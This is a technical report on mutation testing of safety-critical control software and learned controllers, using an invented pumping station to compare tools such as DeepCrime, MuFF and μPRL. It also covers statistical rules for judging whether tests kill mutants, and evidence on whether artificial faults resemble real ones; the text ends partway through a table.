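It is reasonable to require that tests for code like the nuclear device's kill every non-equivalent mutant. The program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state, so a single failed test is enough to kill a mutant. Each mutant differs from the original in one visible place, so an engineer can work out why it survived. People had to examine 154 live mutants across the 15 functions, which is a manageable number.

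They reached 100%, but the result depends partly on how they identified equivalent mutants. They tried to write a test for every live mutant and classed those they could not kill as equivalent, so some of the 48 may have been merely difficult to kill. If five were killable, the true score would be 1,359 out of 1,364, or 99.6%. The score would hardly change, but the tests would have five unnoticed gaps. An applicant can reduce this risk by recording a reason for each mutant classed as equivalent, which the assessor can then check.

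Even a correct score of 100% covers only the chosen mutation operators. The nuclear study used nine, whereas the standard catalogue for C contains 77. Earlier research suggests that a small selection of operators gives almost the same score as the full set, but this does not show whether the changes they make resemble programmers' mistakes. The industrial partners asked for further experiments with real faults that earlier tests had missed.

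A mutation operator cannot alter code that does not exist. Suppose the program for a pumping station has no check for a negative water level. The tests could kill every mutant of the existing lines without using a negative level. Someone has to find the omission by reviewing the requirements or by mutating the sensor's messages, as in DaMAT.

The mutation score also comes from tests of individual functions or from simulation. Pastore and colleagues rule out mutation during acceptance tests in the real operating environment because installing many faulty versions would be expensive and could be dangerous. A perfect score for the pump's software would therefore not show that the tests could detect a fault that appears only with the real pump, such as one that depends on how long the motor takes to stop.

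## Making faulty versions of a learned controller

Engineers can put a fault into a learned controller, such as the pump's neural network, by changing the training data, the training program or the reward (the number that training by trial and error maximises) and then training a new network. They can instead change the weights of the finished network.

### Changing the training or changing the weights

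Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, proposed eight mutation operators of each kind. Those that act before training imitate slips in collecting data or writing the training program. For example, they:

- delete some of the training data;
- give some examples the wrong label;
- add noise to the data;
- remove a layer of the network.

The data operators can change the whole training set or only one type of example. In the invented pumping station, an engineer could delete a tenth of all recorded nights, or only the nights with a fire. The mutant trained without the fire nights would probably run the pump normally on most nights, so it would take a test with a fire to kill it.

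Operators that act after training damage the finished network. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MuFF*, list those of DeepMutation++, the successor to DeepMutation. They include:

- multiplying weights by random noise;
- shuffling the weights of a neuron;
- blocking a neuron's influence on the neurons it feeds;
- exchanging two neurons in the same layer.

A weight operator needs no retraining and can start from the same trained instance that will run the pump. But no engineer shuffles a neuron's weights by accident, so it is hard to say what mistake such a mutant represents. A retrained mutant corresponds to a mistake somebody could make, but training it takes time and compute. How closely either kind resembles real faults is a separate question.

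### From DeepMutation to MuFF

According to *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026), mutation testing of neural networks began in 2018 with DeepMutation and a tool called MuNN. MuNN has five operators, including ones that delete neurons or change weights.

Ma and colleagues soon ran into a problem with the ordinary mutation score. A large test set nearly always contains at least one input that a mutant gets wrong, so the tests kill almost everything. For networks that sort inputs into classes, they therefore count the classes in which the tests expose each mutant:

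score = killed classes, summed over all mutants / (number of mutants × number of classes)

A test kills a class if the original network correctly assigns the input to that class and the mutant does not. As an invented example, suppose the pump's network could only choose between off, half speed and full speed, and the tests killed three classes for the first mutant, two for the second, one for the third and none for the fourth. The ordinary score would be 75%, because the tests detected three of the four mutants. The new score would be 50%, because they killed six of the twelve classes across all four mutants. The new score still counts a single different answer as a detection, even though another random seed alone could cause one.

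DeepCrime, published in 2021, uses only operators that act before training, all based on faults that programmers had reported. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), DeepCrime's developers drew on forum posts, GitHub issues and interviews to propose 35 operators, and implemented 24 of them. The tool trains 20 instances of each mutant and compares them statistically with 20 instances of the original.

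Most of these operators have a setting, such as the share of data to delete. The setting largely determines whether a mutant is useful, because no test can detect a change that is too small and every test can detect one that is too large. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), which describes a tool for generating tests that kill more mutants, DeepCrime tries every value when the setting is chosen from a list. For a numerical range, DeepCrime repeatedly halves the range to find a value whose effect is detectable but not obvious.

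Its score uses the training data as a reference, on the assumption that a network is most sensitive to the examples it learned from. In an example from Kim and colleagues, added noise can be detected with the training data once it affects at least 30% of the examples, but with the test set only from 50%. The test set therefore works over 50 of the 70 percentage points where the training data work, a score of 71%. The score excludes settings where the fault cannot be detected even with the training data.

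Kim and colleagues returned to weight mutants with their own tool, MuFF, because they suspected that the older operators were too crude. Random noise can reverse the sign of a weight, for instance, which may change the network drastically. MuFF only shrinks weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 − inhibition factor)

MuFF uses one operator that shrinks weights throughout the network and another that shrinks only the outgoing weights of selected neurons. With a factor of 0.2, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4. MuFF then searches for a factor just large enough that the change can be detected using the training data.

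To judge the mutants, Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of the mutation score that disappears when a weak test set replaces a strong one:

sensitivity = (strong score − weak score) / strong score

Sensitivity is the relative drop in score from strong tests to weak ones, so scores of 80% and 20% give a sensitivity of 75%. On average over four networks, the sensitivity of MuFF's mutants was 25 percentage points higher than that of DeepCrime's and 60 points higher than that of DeepMutation++'s. MuFF's mutants are therefore good for distinguishing strong tests from weak ones, at least where "weak" means that the difficult inputs have been removed.

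### What the mutants cost

Kim and colleagues also timed how long each tool takes to make one mutant, in seconds:

| Network | DeepMutation++ | MuFF | DeepCrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 13 | 204 | 1,212 |
| Speaker recognition | 19 | 255 | 18,549 |
| Direction of gaze | 14 | 170 | 22,445 |
| Steering a simulated car | 44 | 726 | 39,976 |
| Average | 23 | 339 | 20,545 |

MuFF is on average 61 times faster than DeepCrime, ranging from 6 times faster on the digit task to 132 times faster on the gaze-direction task. MuFF is 15 times slower than DeepMutation++, which does not search for good settings or check that its mutants are stable.

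*TEASMA* (2023) reports that a whole mutation analysis on handwritten digits took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and over 123 hours with DeepCrime, a factor of more than 150. The table makes a different comparison, in which the two tools' times differ by a factor of about 90 on digits and nearly 900 on average. None of these factors will carry over to another network, so an applicant should time a few training runs before promising an assessor a number of mutants.

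Most recent work on speeding up mutation testing tries to test mutants faster after they have been created. Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, summarise each mutant's behaviour from a small sample of test inputs, group similar mutants and fully test only one from each group. This cut testing time by 28% on average and introduced an error of 0.72% in the mutation score. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) also relies on grouping and reports experiments on eight small classifiers.

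Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026) avoid the error in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*. If a mutation affects only the fifth layer of a network, the first four layers produce the same values as in the original, so their tool, Mure, computes those values once and reuses them. Mure reduced computation by 45% on average over 15 networks, with exactly the same score. For evidence that an assessor will check, a smaller saving with no error is probably better. But the method requires the early layers to be unchanged, and retraining normally changes all of them.

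Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict mutants without retraining. From 71 classifiers they made 25,252 pairs of an original and a retrained mutant. They used pairs from some of the classifiers to train a second network to predict how a given training mistake would change the weights. On nine classifiers that the second network had not seen, they compared the test inputs that exposed the predicted mutants with those that exposed the retrained ones. The median overlap between the two sets of inputs was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random weight changes of the same size reached 0.13, and the prediction beat them on only five of the nine classifiers. The method cannot yet replace retraining, and they tried it only on simple classifiers, not on controllers.

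### Real faults in training by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error instead of from a fixed set of examples with correct answers. It acts in a simulator and receives a reward after its actions, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) presents a mutation tool developed specifically for reinforcement learning.

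They began with a catalogue of real faults. From GitHub and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites they collected 2,787 posts, issues and code changes, and two people classified each one. Agreement between them was only moderate at first (0.546, where 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.926 after discussion. The catalogue contains 48 types of fault in eight groups. Several could easily occur in the pumping station:

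- The reward does not cover everything the controller might do. If it penalises low water and high electricity bills but not switching, training may produce a controller that wears out the motor.
- The controller lacks a necessary input, such as whether the fire brigade is drawing water.
- The discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, is too low. The controller then saves electricity now and leaves the tank empty in the evening.
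- Training stops too early.

Thomas and colleagues derived 15 mutation operators from the catalogue and implemented eight. These eight change:

- the discount factor;
- the length of training;
- the number of random actions before learning starts;
- the number of steps between updates of the controller;
- the strength of a term that keeps its actions varied;
- the lowest rate of random exploration;
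- the frequency with which a second, slower network copies the one in training;
- the speed with which that second network follows when it changes gradually.

The other seven operators include ones that make the reward sparser or change its scale. Thomas and colleagues left out operators that need custom code for each application, which is understandable in a general tool, so none of the eight they kept alters the reward, and none of the 15 comes from the group of faults that includes missing inputs. For the pump, a wrong reward or a missing input seems more dangerous than a slightly wrong update frequency, so the applicant would have to write operators for both.

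Each of the four training algorithms in the experiments was compatible with only four or five of the eight operators.

### From pairs of controllers to a mutation score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train ten instances of the original controller, each with its own random seed.
2. For each operator, pick five settings at random. Train ten mutants with each setting, using the same ten seeds.
3. Discard the settings whose mutants are undetectable or too easy to detect.
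4. Run the original and the mutant from each pair on a set of tests, and count their successes and failures.
5. Decide which pairs the tests have killed, and combine the results into a score.

The seed determines the starting conditions used in a controller's training. Both controllers in a pair are therefore trained on the same sequence of starting conditions, or on the first part of it if the mutation shortens training. This removes one source of accidental differences between them.

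For four operators, the procedure requires 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 mutants and ten originals. If the pump's controller took two hours to train (an invented figure), training all 210 would take 420 hours on one computer, or 17.5 days.

A test is a starting condition, because what happens afterwards depends on the controller. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, the starting condition is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. For the pump, it could be the water level, demand forecast and electricity price at midnight. The run could count as a success if the water level stayed between 1 and 4.5 metres for the next 24 hours.

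Thomas and colleagues compare the two controllers in each pair using Fisher's exact test. Given the total number of failures, it calculates the probability that they would split at least this unevenly between the two controllers if the mutation made no difference. If this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05, they count the pair as killed by the tests.

Suppose the original pump controller succeeds in 98 of 100 runs. These are the results for three invented mutants:

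| Original | Mutant | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.033 | killed |
| 98 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 0.058 | survives |
| 98 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 0.10 | survives |

A single additional success is enough to change the verdict. The mutant with 92 successes survives although it fails four times as often as the original. The number of runs also affects the verdict. If the original succeeds in 49 of 50 runs and the mutant in 45 of 50, the success rates are the same as in the first row, but the p-value is 0.20 and the mutant survives. The applicant should therefore fix the number of runs before testing.

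Thomas and colleagues checked their verdicts with bootstrap sampling, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the results at random. The bootstrap verdicts matched the original ones for 88% of about 1,700 mutant instances, so roughly one verdict in eight depended on the method.

The next step combines the ten pairs:

killing rate = killed pairs / (all pairs − pairs in which the original fails more often)

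The tests kill a setting if its killing rate is at least one half. Suppose the original fails more often in two of the ten pairs, and the tests kill four of the other eight. The two pairs are excluded, so the killing rate is 4/8 and the tests kill the setting. If the two pairs were counted, the rate would be 4/10, which is too low.

This exclusion can inflate the killing rate. If a mutation improved the controller in nine pairs and made it significantly worse in the tenth, the rate would be 1/1, or 100%. An assessor should ask how many pairs the applicant excluded.

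Two filters remove unsuitable mutants before the score is calculated. Both replay the starting conditions from training:

- If these conditions do not kill a setting, its mutants are *likely equivalent* to the original.
- If a mutant fails, on average over the pairs, in more than 90% of the conditions in which the original succeeds, it is *trivial*. Any test would kill it, so it would raise the score without revealing anything about the tests.

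A "likely equivalent" mutant has only behaved much like the original under the conditions of its training, unlike a program that compiles to the same machine code as the original. Suppose that training never included a fire on a night with cheap electricity, and that a mutant fails only on such nights. The filter would discard it as likely equivalent, although the tests ought to kill just this sort of mutant.

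For the mutants that remain, the score is an average of averages:

mutation score = average over all operators of (average killing rate over the operator's settings)

If one operator has two settings with killing rates of 0.6 and 0.2, its average is 0.4. If another has one setting with a rate of 0.8, the score is (0.4 + 0.8)/2, or 0.6. Each operator therefore has equal weight, however many settings it has.

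### Results on four simulated tasks

Thomas and colleagues tried μPRL on CartPole and three harder tasks: landing a spacecraft between two flags (LunarLander), parking a car (Parking), and controlling a human-like robot (Humanoid). They used two training algorithms for each task, and for each operator they kept the usable setting closest to the original value.

They then compared weak and strong tests. For the weak tests, they generated 200 random starting conditions and kept the 50 in which the original controller stayed furthest from failure. For the strong tests, they trained a separate network to predict where each mutant would fail and used it to choose 100 difficult conditions.

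| Task | Training algorithm | Weak tests' score | Strong tests' score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| CartPole | PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Parking | SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Parking | TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
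| Humanoid | TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The last column averages the sensitivities of the individual operators, so it does not follow exactly from the two scores beside it.

On CartPole, the mutants barely distinguish strong tests from weak ones. The DQN controller performs so poorly that even easy tests kill many of its mutants. With PPO, on average only a tenth of the settings produced mutants that the training conditions could kill. The gap between strong and weak tests is much wider on the harder tasks, and Thomas and colleagues conclude that their operators are effective at distinguishing the two.

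The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the strong tests in two ways. There are twice as many of them, and with 100 runs Fisher's test can detect differences that it misses with 50. Thomas and colleagues also used the mutants to help choose the strong tests, whereas a test team normally designs its tests without knowing the faults in advance. The strong scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary careful testing would achieve.

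Sensitivity can also make a poor result look good. For Humanoid with SAC, it is 1.00 because the weak tests killed no mutants, but the strong tests scored only 0.17. For Humanoid with TQC, the value of 0.50 comes from a single operator. An applicant who reports sensitivity should always report the weak and strong test scores too.

RLMutation, an earlier tool, did worse in the same comparison. It has 11 operators at three levels (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023, *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*). Some disturb what the controller receives during training, for example by adding noise to the reward or repeating the previous observation. Others imitate programming mistakes, such as a wrong loss function (the formula that training minimises), and others change the design of the network.

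Thomas and colleagues ran their weak and strong tests on the published RLMutation mutants for CartPole and LunarLander. Both kinds of test scored between 0.82 and 1.00, and the sensitivity never exceeded 0.04. Most of these mutants were evidently too easy to kill. Tambon and colleagues had noticed this with several operators, including the wrong loss function, whose mutants failed in every test environment they generated. They also found that whether subtler mutants counted as killed depended on the definition of "killed".

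Part of μPRL's advantage may come from its filters and choice of settings rather than from better operators. Thomas and colleagues selected subtle settings for their own tool but used RLMutation's mutants as published. The two tools also cover different mistakes, because μPRL is meant for developers who use an established reinforcement learning library, while many of RLMutation's operators imitate errors in writing the algorithm from scratch. A company that writes its own training code would have reason to use both.

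### The distance to industrial control

All four tasks are simulations in which a failure does no harm and the software detects immediately whether a run has succeeded. At the pumping station, a poor decision in the morning may not empty the tank until the evening, and someone has to decide how long a run should last and what counts as success. The simulator must also reproduce the real pipes and pump accurately enough, or the tests may kill mutants for failures that could never happen in the real tank.

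The newer tools described above are no closer to industrial use. The DeepMutation successors that aim to speed up testing or avoid retraining were all tested on classifiers. Kim and colleagues tried MuFF on a steering network, the nearest thing to a controller in this work, but they compared its steering angles with recorded ones instead of letting it drive. An error in one angle therefore could not affect the next image the way it would on a road.

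μPRL does test controllers in a closed loop, so its procedure is the more natural starting point for the pump. The applicant would need a simulator that can start from any water level, demand forecast and electricity price, and extra operators for the reward and for missing inputs. The high-level trip also needs attention. If it stays active in the simulator, it will stop a faulty controller from overfilling the tank, and the run will look like a success. To find out whether the tests can detect a bad controller, the applicant should count every intervention by the trip as a failure.

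## Deciding whether a faulty version was detected when training is random

Suppose two assessors want to know whether the pumping station's tests can detect a controller trained on too little data. They use the same records, tests and mutation operator, which deletes a tenth of the data. Each trains 20 normal controllers and 20 mutants. One concludes that the tests kill the mutant, and the other that it survives. They disagree because they used different random seeds and so compared different trained instances, not because either made a mistake.

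### DeepCrime's rule

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, set out a rule that many later studies use:

1. Train the original 20 times and the mutant 20 times.
2. Measure the accuracy of all 40 instances on the same test set.
3. Count the mutant as killed if the p-value is below 0.05 and the effect size is at least 0.5.

The effect size is Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two average accuracies / standard deviation of the instances

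Cohen's d compares the difference with the normal variation between instances.

With only 20 instances of each, the second condition has no effect. In a standard t-test on two groups of 20, the p-value reaches 0.05 only when the observed d is at least about 0.64, so any result that meets the first condition also meets the second. The 0.5 threshold starts to matter at about 32 instances of each. With 20, a mutant with a true d of 0.5 has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance. The RLMutation paper by Tambon and colleagues also mentions a filter that excludes mutations if the comparison has less than an 80% chance of detecting them.

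### The same rule on different instances

Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often the verdict depends on the instances. They used DeepCrime's handwritten-digit network and its operator for deleting training data. They trained 200 healthy instances (those without a deliberate fault) and 200 more for each of five deletion levels, or 1,200 in total.

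To test DeepCrime's rule on healthy models, they split the 200 healthy instances in half and treated one half as unknown. They drew 20 instances from each half and applied the rule, repeating both steps 100 times. They repeated this process 50 times with new splits. For the other comparisons, the unknown instances came from the mutants.

The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the chance that two assessors disagree if each trains a separate set of instances.

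| Training data deleted | Comparisons that report a mutant | Chance that two assessors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None (healthy) | 6% | 11% |
| 3.12% | 13% | 23% |
| 9.29% | 45% | 50% |
| 12.38% | 47% | 50% |
| 18.57% | 85% | 26% |
| 30.93% | 100% | 0% |

The 6% for healthy models is close to the expected rate, because a significance threshold of 0.05 produces about one false alarm in 20. The middle rows are more serious, because with 9.29% or 12.38% of the data missing, the verdict is about as reliable as a coin toss.

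The same problem appears in DeepCrime's published instances, where the test set kills the mutant missing 9.29% of the data but not the one missing 12.38%.

Such reversals also affect the mutation score, because one chance verdict can send DeepCrime's binary search into the wrong half of the range. In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the training data can detect any deletion above 5%, and the test set any deletion above 25%. The score is 0.74/0.94, or 79%. If another set of instances put the test set's limit at 15%, the score would be 89% with the same tests.

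### Estimating a probability of detection

Tambon and colleagues propose replacing the yes/no verdict with a probability:

1. Train 200 instances of the original and 200 of the mutant.
2. Draw 20 of each at random and apply DeepCrime's rule. Do this 100 times and count the kills, k.
3. Describe the kill probability with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Before the first comparison, every value is equally likely. Afterwards the curve is Beta(1 + k, 101 − k), which is called the posterior.
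4. Resample the trained instances with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this 100 times and average the curves.
5. Compare the averaged curve with two ideal ones, in which either all 100 comparisons or none of them report a mutant.

For the last step they use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap:

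similarity ratio = distance from the "never a mutant" curve / distance from the "always a mutant" curve

A ratio of 1 favours neither conclusion. Higher values are evidence that the tests kill the mutant:

| Similarity ratio | Evidence that the tests kill the mutant |
|---|---|
| 0.97 to 1.03 | negligible |
| 1.03 to 1.09 | weak |
| 1.09 to 1.15 | medium |
| 1.15 to 1.22 | strong |
| above 1.22 | very strong |

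Ratios below 0.97 are evidence against a kill, graded in similar bands down to 0.82. The limit of 0.82 is the highest ratio they found for healthy models, and they spaced the other bands like the usual labels for Cohen's d. They accept that the intermediate bands might seem arbitrary.

Resampling widens the interval for the mutant missing 18.57% of the data. If a single round gave 85 kills in 100 comparisons, the posterior would be Beta(86, 16), with a mean of 86/102, or 0.84, and a 95% interval from roughly 0.77 to 0.91. The actual averaged curve has an estimate of 0.8 and an interval 0.4 wide, because it also accounts for the 200 instances being only a sample of all those that training could produce. The similarity ratio is 1.05, which is weak evidence of a kill.

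The two mutants on which DeepCrime's instances gave opposite verdicts both have a ratio of 1.00, so the method treats them alike. Tambon and colleagues suggest a cautious threshold, accepting only ratios of at least 1.15. By that standard the test set kills one of the five mutants, the one missing 30.93% of the data, while DeepCrime's instances gave three kills.

However, the averaged curve has a higher ratio than the single-round curve for 85 kills, even though it is less certain. The single-round curve is so narrow that it hardly overlaps either ideal curve, so its ratio is only about 1.00. An assessor would learn more from the estimate and its interval than from the ratio.

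To find out how many instances the method needs, Tambon and colleagues repeated it with samples of 25 to 190 instances drawn from the 200. The error shrank as the samples grew, and they call it relatively small at 190. It was largest for faults of medium size, whose verdicts are also the least reliable. Two companies that each trained 190 new instances would probably get results that differ more than these samples did, because any two samples of 190 from the same 200 share at least 180 instances.

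If the pump's controller takes two hours to train, 200 mutants would take 400 hours for each setting of each operator, and the 200 originals would take another 400. Few applicants could do this for many settings.

### Rules and checks since 2025

Most later work has kept DeepCrime's rule. *TopoMap* (2025), a study of which test inputs expose faults, retrains the original and each mutant 20 times. *Deep4ge* (2026), a dataset of faulty training runs, follows the rule and discards every surviving mutant as likely equivalent. At the rates in the experiment on digits, such a filter would more than half the time discard the mutant missing 9.29% of the data.

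For MuFF, Kim and colleagues added a stability check before the verdict. They start with 20 mutant instances and add more, up to 100, until the relative standard error is below 5%:

relative standard error = standard deviation / (√number of instances × average accuracy)

They also applied the check to DeepCrime's mutants at 20 instances. On the network that estimates gaze direction, 13 operators had at least one unstable setting.

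The check finds mutants whose accuracy varies widely, but it misses cases where the detection verdict is close. The healthy digit networks have an average accuracy of 99.15% and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, so their relative standard error with 20 instances is about 0.01%, and they pass easily. The mutants with missing data also pass easily, although some of them are about as likely to be judged detected as undetected.

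In *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) found that adding tests can cause a mutant that was killed, or detected, to no longer count as killed. In their experiment, 800 tests killed a mutant of a digit-recognition network, but the same tests plus 100 more did not. The extra tests may be easy for both the original network and the mutant, or too hard for both, which shrinks the difference in average accuracy.

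They therefore apply Fisher's exact test to each input separately. If 17 of 20 originals and 11 of 20 mutants get an input right, the p-value is 0.082 and the input does not kill the mutant. If 18 originals get it right, the p-value is 0.031 and the input kills the mutant. One such input is enough, so adding tests can never reverse a kill. For the pump, an input would be a starting condition.

If one killing input is enough to count a version as detected, each additional input raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 100 independent inputs had a 2% chance of a false alarm (an invented figure), 87% of comparisons between healthy models would produce at least one. Kim and colleagues allow users to require more than one killing input. Comparing healthy models with each other would show how many to require, but the proposal has not yet been evaluated experimentally.

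In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues (2026) train each model only five times and estimate how likely each input is to expose a mutant. Five runs leave that probability uncertain. Even if an input exposes the mutant in all five, the 90% interval that Humbatova and colleagues use extends down to 65%, compared with 88% for 20 out of 20.

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) also uses five runs, but gives the healthy and faulty versions the same seeds, as μPRL does for controllers. If there were no real difference, the faulty version would still do worse in all five pairs 3% of the time (1/32), and in at least four pairs 19% of the time. If the comparison counts only which version does worse in each pair, five pairs are therefore convincing only if they all agree.

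For robot software, *UAMTERS* (2026) runs each model repeatedly and uses a binomial test to decide whether the differences occur more often than expected by chance. This accounts for randomness while the robot is running, but it does not show whether another training run would have given the same verdict.

### When a significant difference is harmless

None of these rules measures whether a difference matters. Suppose the original pump controller succeeds in 98.0% of 10,000 simulated runs and a mutant in 97.5% (invented figures). Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the mutant counts as killed. With the same success rates over 1,000 runs, the p-value is about 0.55 and the mutant survives, although neither controller has changed.

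An effect-size threshold does not solve this, because Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation across trained instances. For the digit network, half a standard deviation is 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. If the pump controller's success rate had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a drop of less than 2 points would not meet the same threshold, even if it could leave the hydrants without water.

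### A criterion based on harm

DeepCrime's rule also compares two groups of instances, whereas the assessor of the pumping station has to approve or reject a single controller. A more useful question is how often the tests would reject one faulty controller. To answer it, the applicant has to fix four things:

- the smallest fault that is harmful;
- the minimum probability that the tests reject a controller with that fault;
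- the confidence required in the result;
- the maximum share of healthy controllers that the tests may reject.

In an invented example, the tests consist of 1,000 deliberately difficult nights. A healthy controller fails on 2% of them, and the designers consider a 5% failure rate harmful. The tests reject any controller that fails on more than 32 nights. By the binomial distribution, the chance of rejecting a controller with a 2% failure rate is below 1%, and so is the chance of accepting one with a 5% failure rate. With only 100 nights and a limit of four failures, the tests would reject about 5% of the healthy controllers and only 56% of the harmful ones.

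The mutant that succeeds on 97.5% of nights is no longer a problem. Its 2.5% failure rate is below the harmful level, and a test of 1,000 nights would reject it about 7% of the time. A test of 10,000 nights with a limit of 320 failures would almost never reject it. Additional runs make the decision more accurate without causing ever smaller differences to count as kills.

The applicant then has to link the harmful level to a mutation operator. Suppose a separate, larger simulation shows that controllers reach a 5% failure rate when 15% of the training data are missing. The criterion could be that the tests reject at least 90% of controllers trained with 15% of the data deleted and at most 10% of healthy ones, with both statements holding with 95% confidence.

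If the true probability of rejection were only 90%, the tests would reject all 29 faulty controllers with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A result of 29 out of 29 therefore meets the first requirement. To allow for one miss, the applicant needs 46 controllers. The same numbers apply to the healthy controllers, with no rejections among 29 or at most one among 46. At two hours per controller, two groups of 29 take 116 hours to train, compared with 800 hours for two groups of 200.

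A controller trained on complete data can still turn out badly, and rejecting it would not be a false alarm. The applicant should therefore use the larger simulation to confirm that the healthy controllers work properly. The applicant also has to fix the number of controllers before training, or it could keep adding more until the result looked good. If the tests miss too many mutants, the applicant can add more nights or harder ones, but then has to train new mutants, because the old ones influenced the choice of tests.

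## Whether artificial faults stand in for real ones

Suppose the pumping station's tests reject all 29 controllers trained with 15% of the data deleted. The deletion is an artificial fault, so the result is useful only if tests that detect such faults also detect the mistakes people really make. Researchers have fairly good evidence that they often do for conventional code, but the evidence for neural networks is newer and weaker, and most of it comes from classifiers, not controllers.

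### Tests that detect real faults in conventional code

In 1996, Daran and Thévenod-Fosse compared 24 mutants with 12 real faults in a student's program, written from the specification of safety-critical nuclear software. They recorded the errors (wrong internal states) that each fault caused. Of the 2,272 errors caused by mutants, 85% also occurred with the real faults. That figure does not measure how many of the real faults' errors the mutants reproduced. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce also point out in *Mutations* that 12 faults from one program are a very small sample.

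Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault they had a faulty version, a version that differed only in the fix, and the developers' tests. They compared pairs of test suites that were identical except for one test that exposed the fault. If mutants can stand in for real faults, the suite with this test should kill more mutants.

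The mutation score rose in 362 of 480 pairs (75%), but partly because some of the added tests executed more code. It rose in 94% of pairs where the added test reached new statements and in only 59% of pairs where it did not. The lower figure is more relevant to safety-critical software, whose tests often execute every statement already.

Even when the score rises, the increase may be small. The added tests that reached no new statements killed two more mutants on average. The study generated about 640 mutants per fault, so two more kills raise the score by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding the one test that exposes a real fault could move a suite's score from 95.0% to only 95.3%. An assessor will therefore learn more from the list of surviving mutants than from a small difference in the score.

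For 95 of the 357 faults (27%), the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that stronger versions of existing operators could imitate 25 of these faults and new operators another seven, including a division that drops the decimals. They found no suitable operator for the other 63. Of those 63, 30 were in a mathematics library, where they made up 28% of all faults, compared with 13% in the other four programs. Control software that does a lot of calculation may also have a high share of such faults.

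A 2021 study at Google reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* cites it as evidence that tests written to kill mutants also detect real bugs in production software. The Google researchers analysed almost 15 million mutants as well as past fixes of high-priority faults. They concluded that mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant, which could have prevented the bug if a developer had written a test to kill it.

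### Faults that look different from mutants

Gopinath and colleagues compared the text of real code changes with mutation operators. They sampled changes from more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell, and identified bug fixes with a classifier that was right about 79% of the time. A typical fault involved three or four tokens (names, numbers or signs), whereas a standard operator changes one. Among single-line changes, 65% of the edits in C and 81% in Haskell fitted none of the traditional operators.

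This does not contradict Just and colleagues, because the same test can detect two faults that look quite different. Suppose a programmer writes the speed limiter's condition as `speed > 100 + 2 * margin`, where the margin is 5. The mistake adds four tokens, and no common mutation operator would produce it. But a test with an input of 105 detects both this mistake and the mutant that compares the speed with 110.

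The difference in appearance between mutants and real faults matters more if an applicant wants to use a mutation score to estimate the share of real faults that the tests detect. Tests that kill 95% of mutants do not necessarily detect 95% of real faults, because the two groups contain different kinds of mistake in different proportions.

The same doubt applies to faults injected into running software. Natella, Winter and colleagues examined how defects inside C and C++ components cause errors at the components' interfaces. They found that the usual substitutes, such as flipped bits and random or boundary values, do not accurately imitate these errors.

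### Measuring resemblance in neural networks

Real faults in neural networks are hard to collect. Researchers in an earlier survey could reproduce only about 3% of the faults reported in GitHub issues and Stack Overflow posts. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, published in December 2025, uses 86 reproducible faults from four public collections. CleanML contains faults in training data, such as missing values and duplicates. DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML contain faults in training programs, most often badly chosen training settings or activation functions (the functions that determine a neuron's output).

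The researchers made retrained mutants with DeepCrime and weight mutants with DeepMutation++. They compared each mutant with the corresponding real fault as follows:

1. Train five instances of the faulty network, five of the fixed network and five of each retrained mutant. For weight mutants, alter the five fixed instances instead.
2. Pair every faulty or mutant instance with a fixed one. A test input detects the fault or mutant in a pair if the fixed instance gets the input right and its partner gets it wrong.
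3. For each input, calculate the share of pairs in which it does so. This is its detection probability.

They then calculated two measures, each summed over all test inputs:

coupling strength = sum of the smaller of the two detection probabilities / sum of the mutant's detection probabilities

overlap = sum of the smaller of the two detection probabilities / sum of the larger

In an invented example, somebody has trained the pump's controller without telling it when the fire brigade is drawing water. The mutant has a tenth of its training data missing, and there are four test nights:

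| Test night | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
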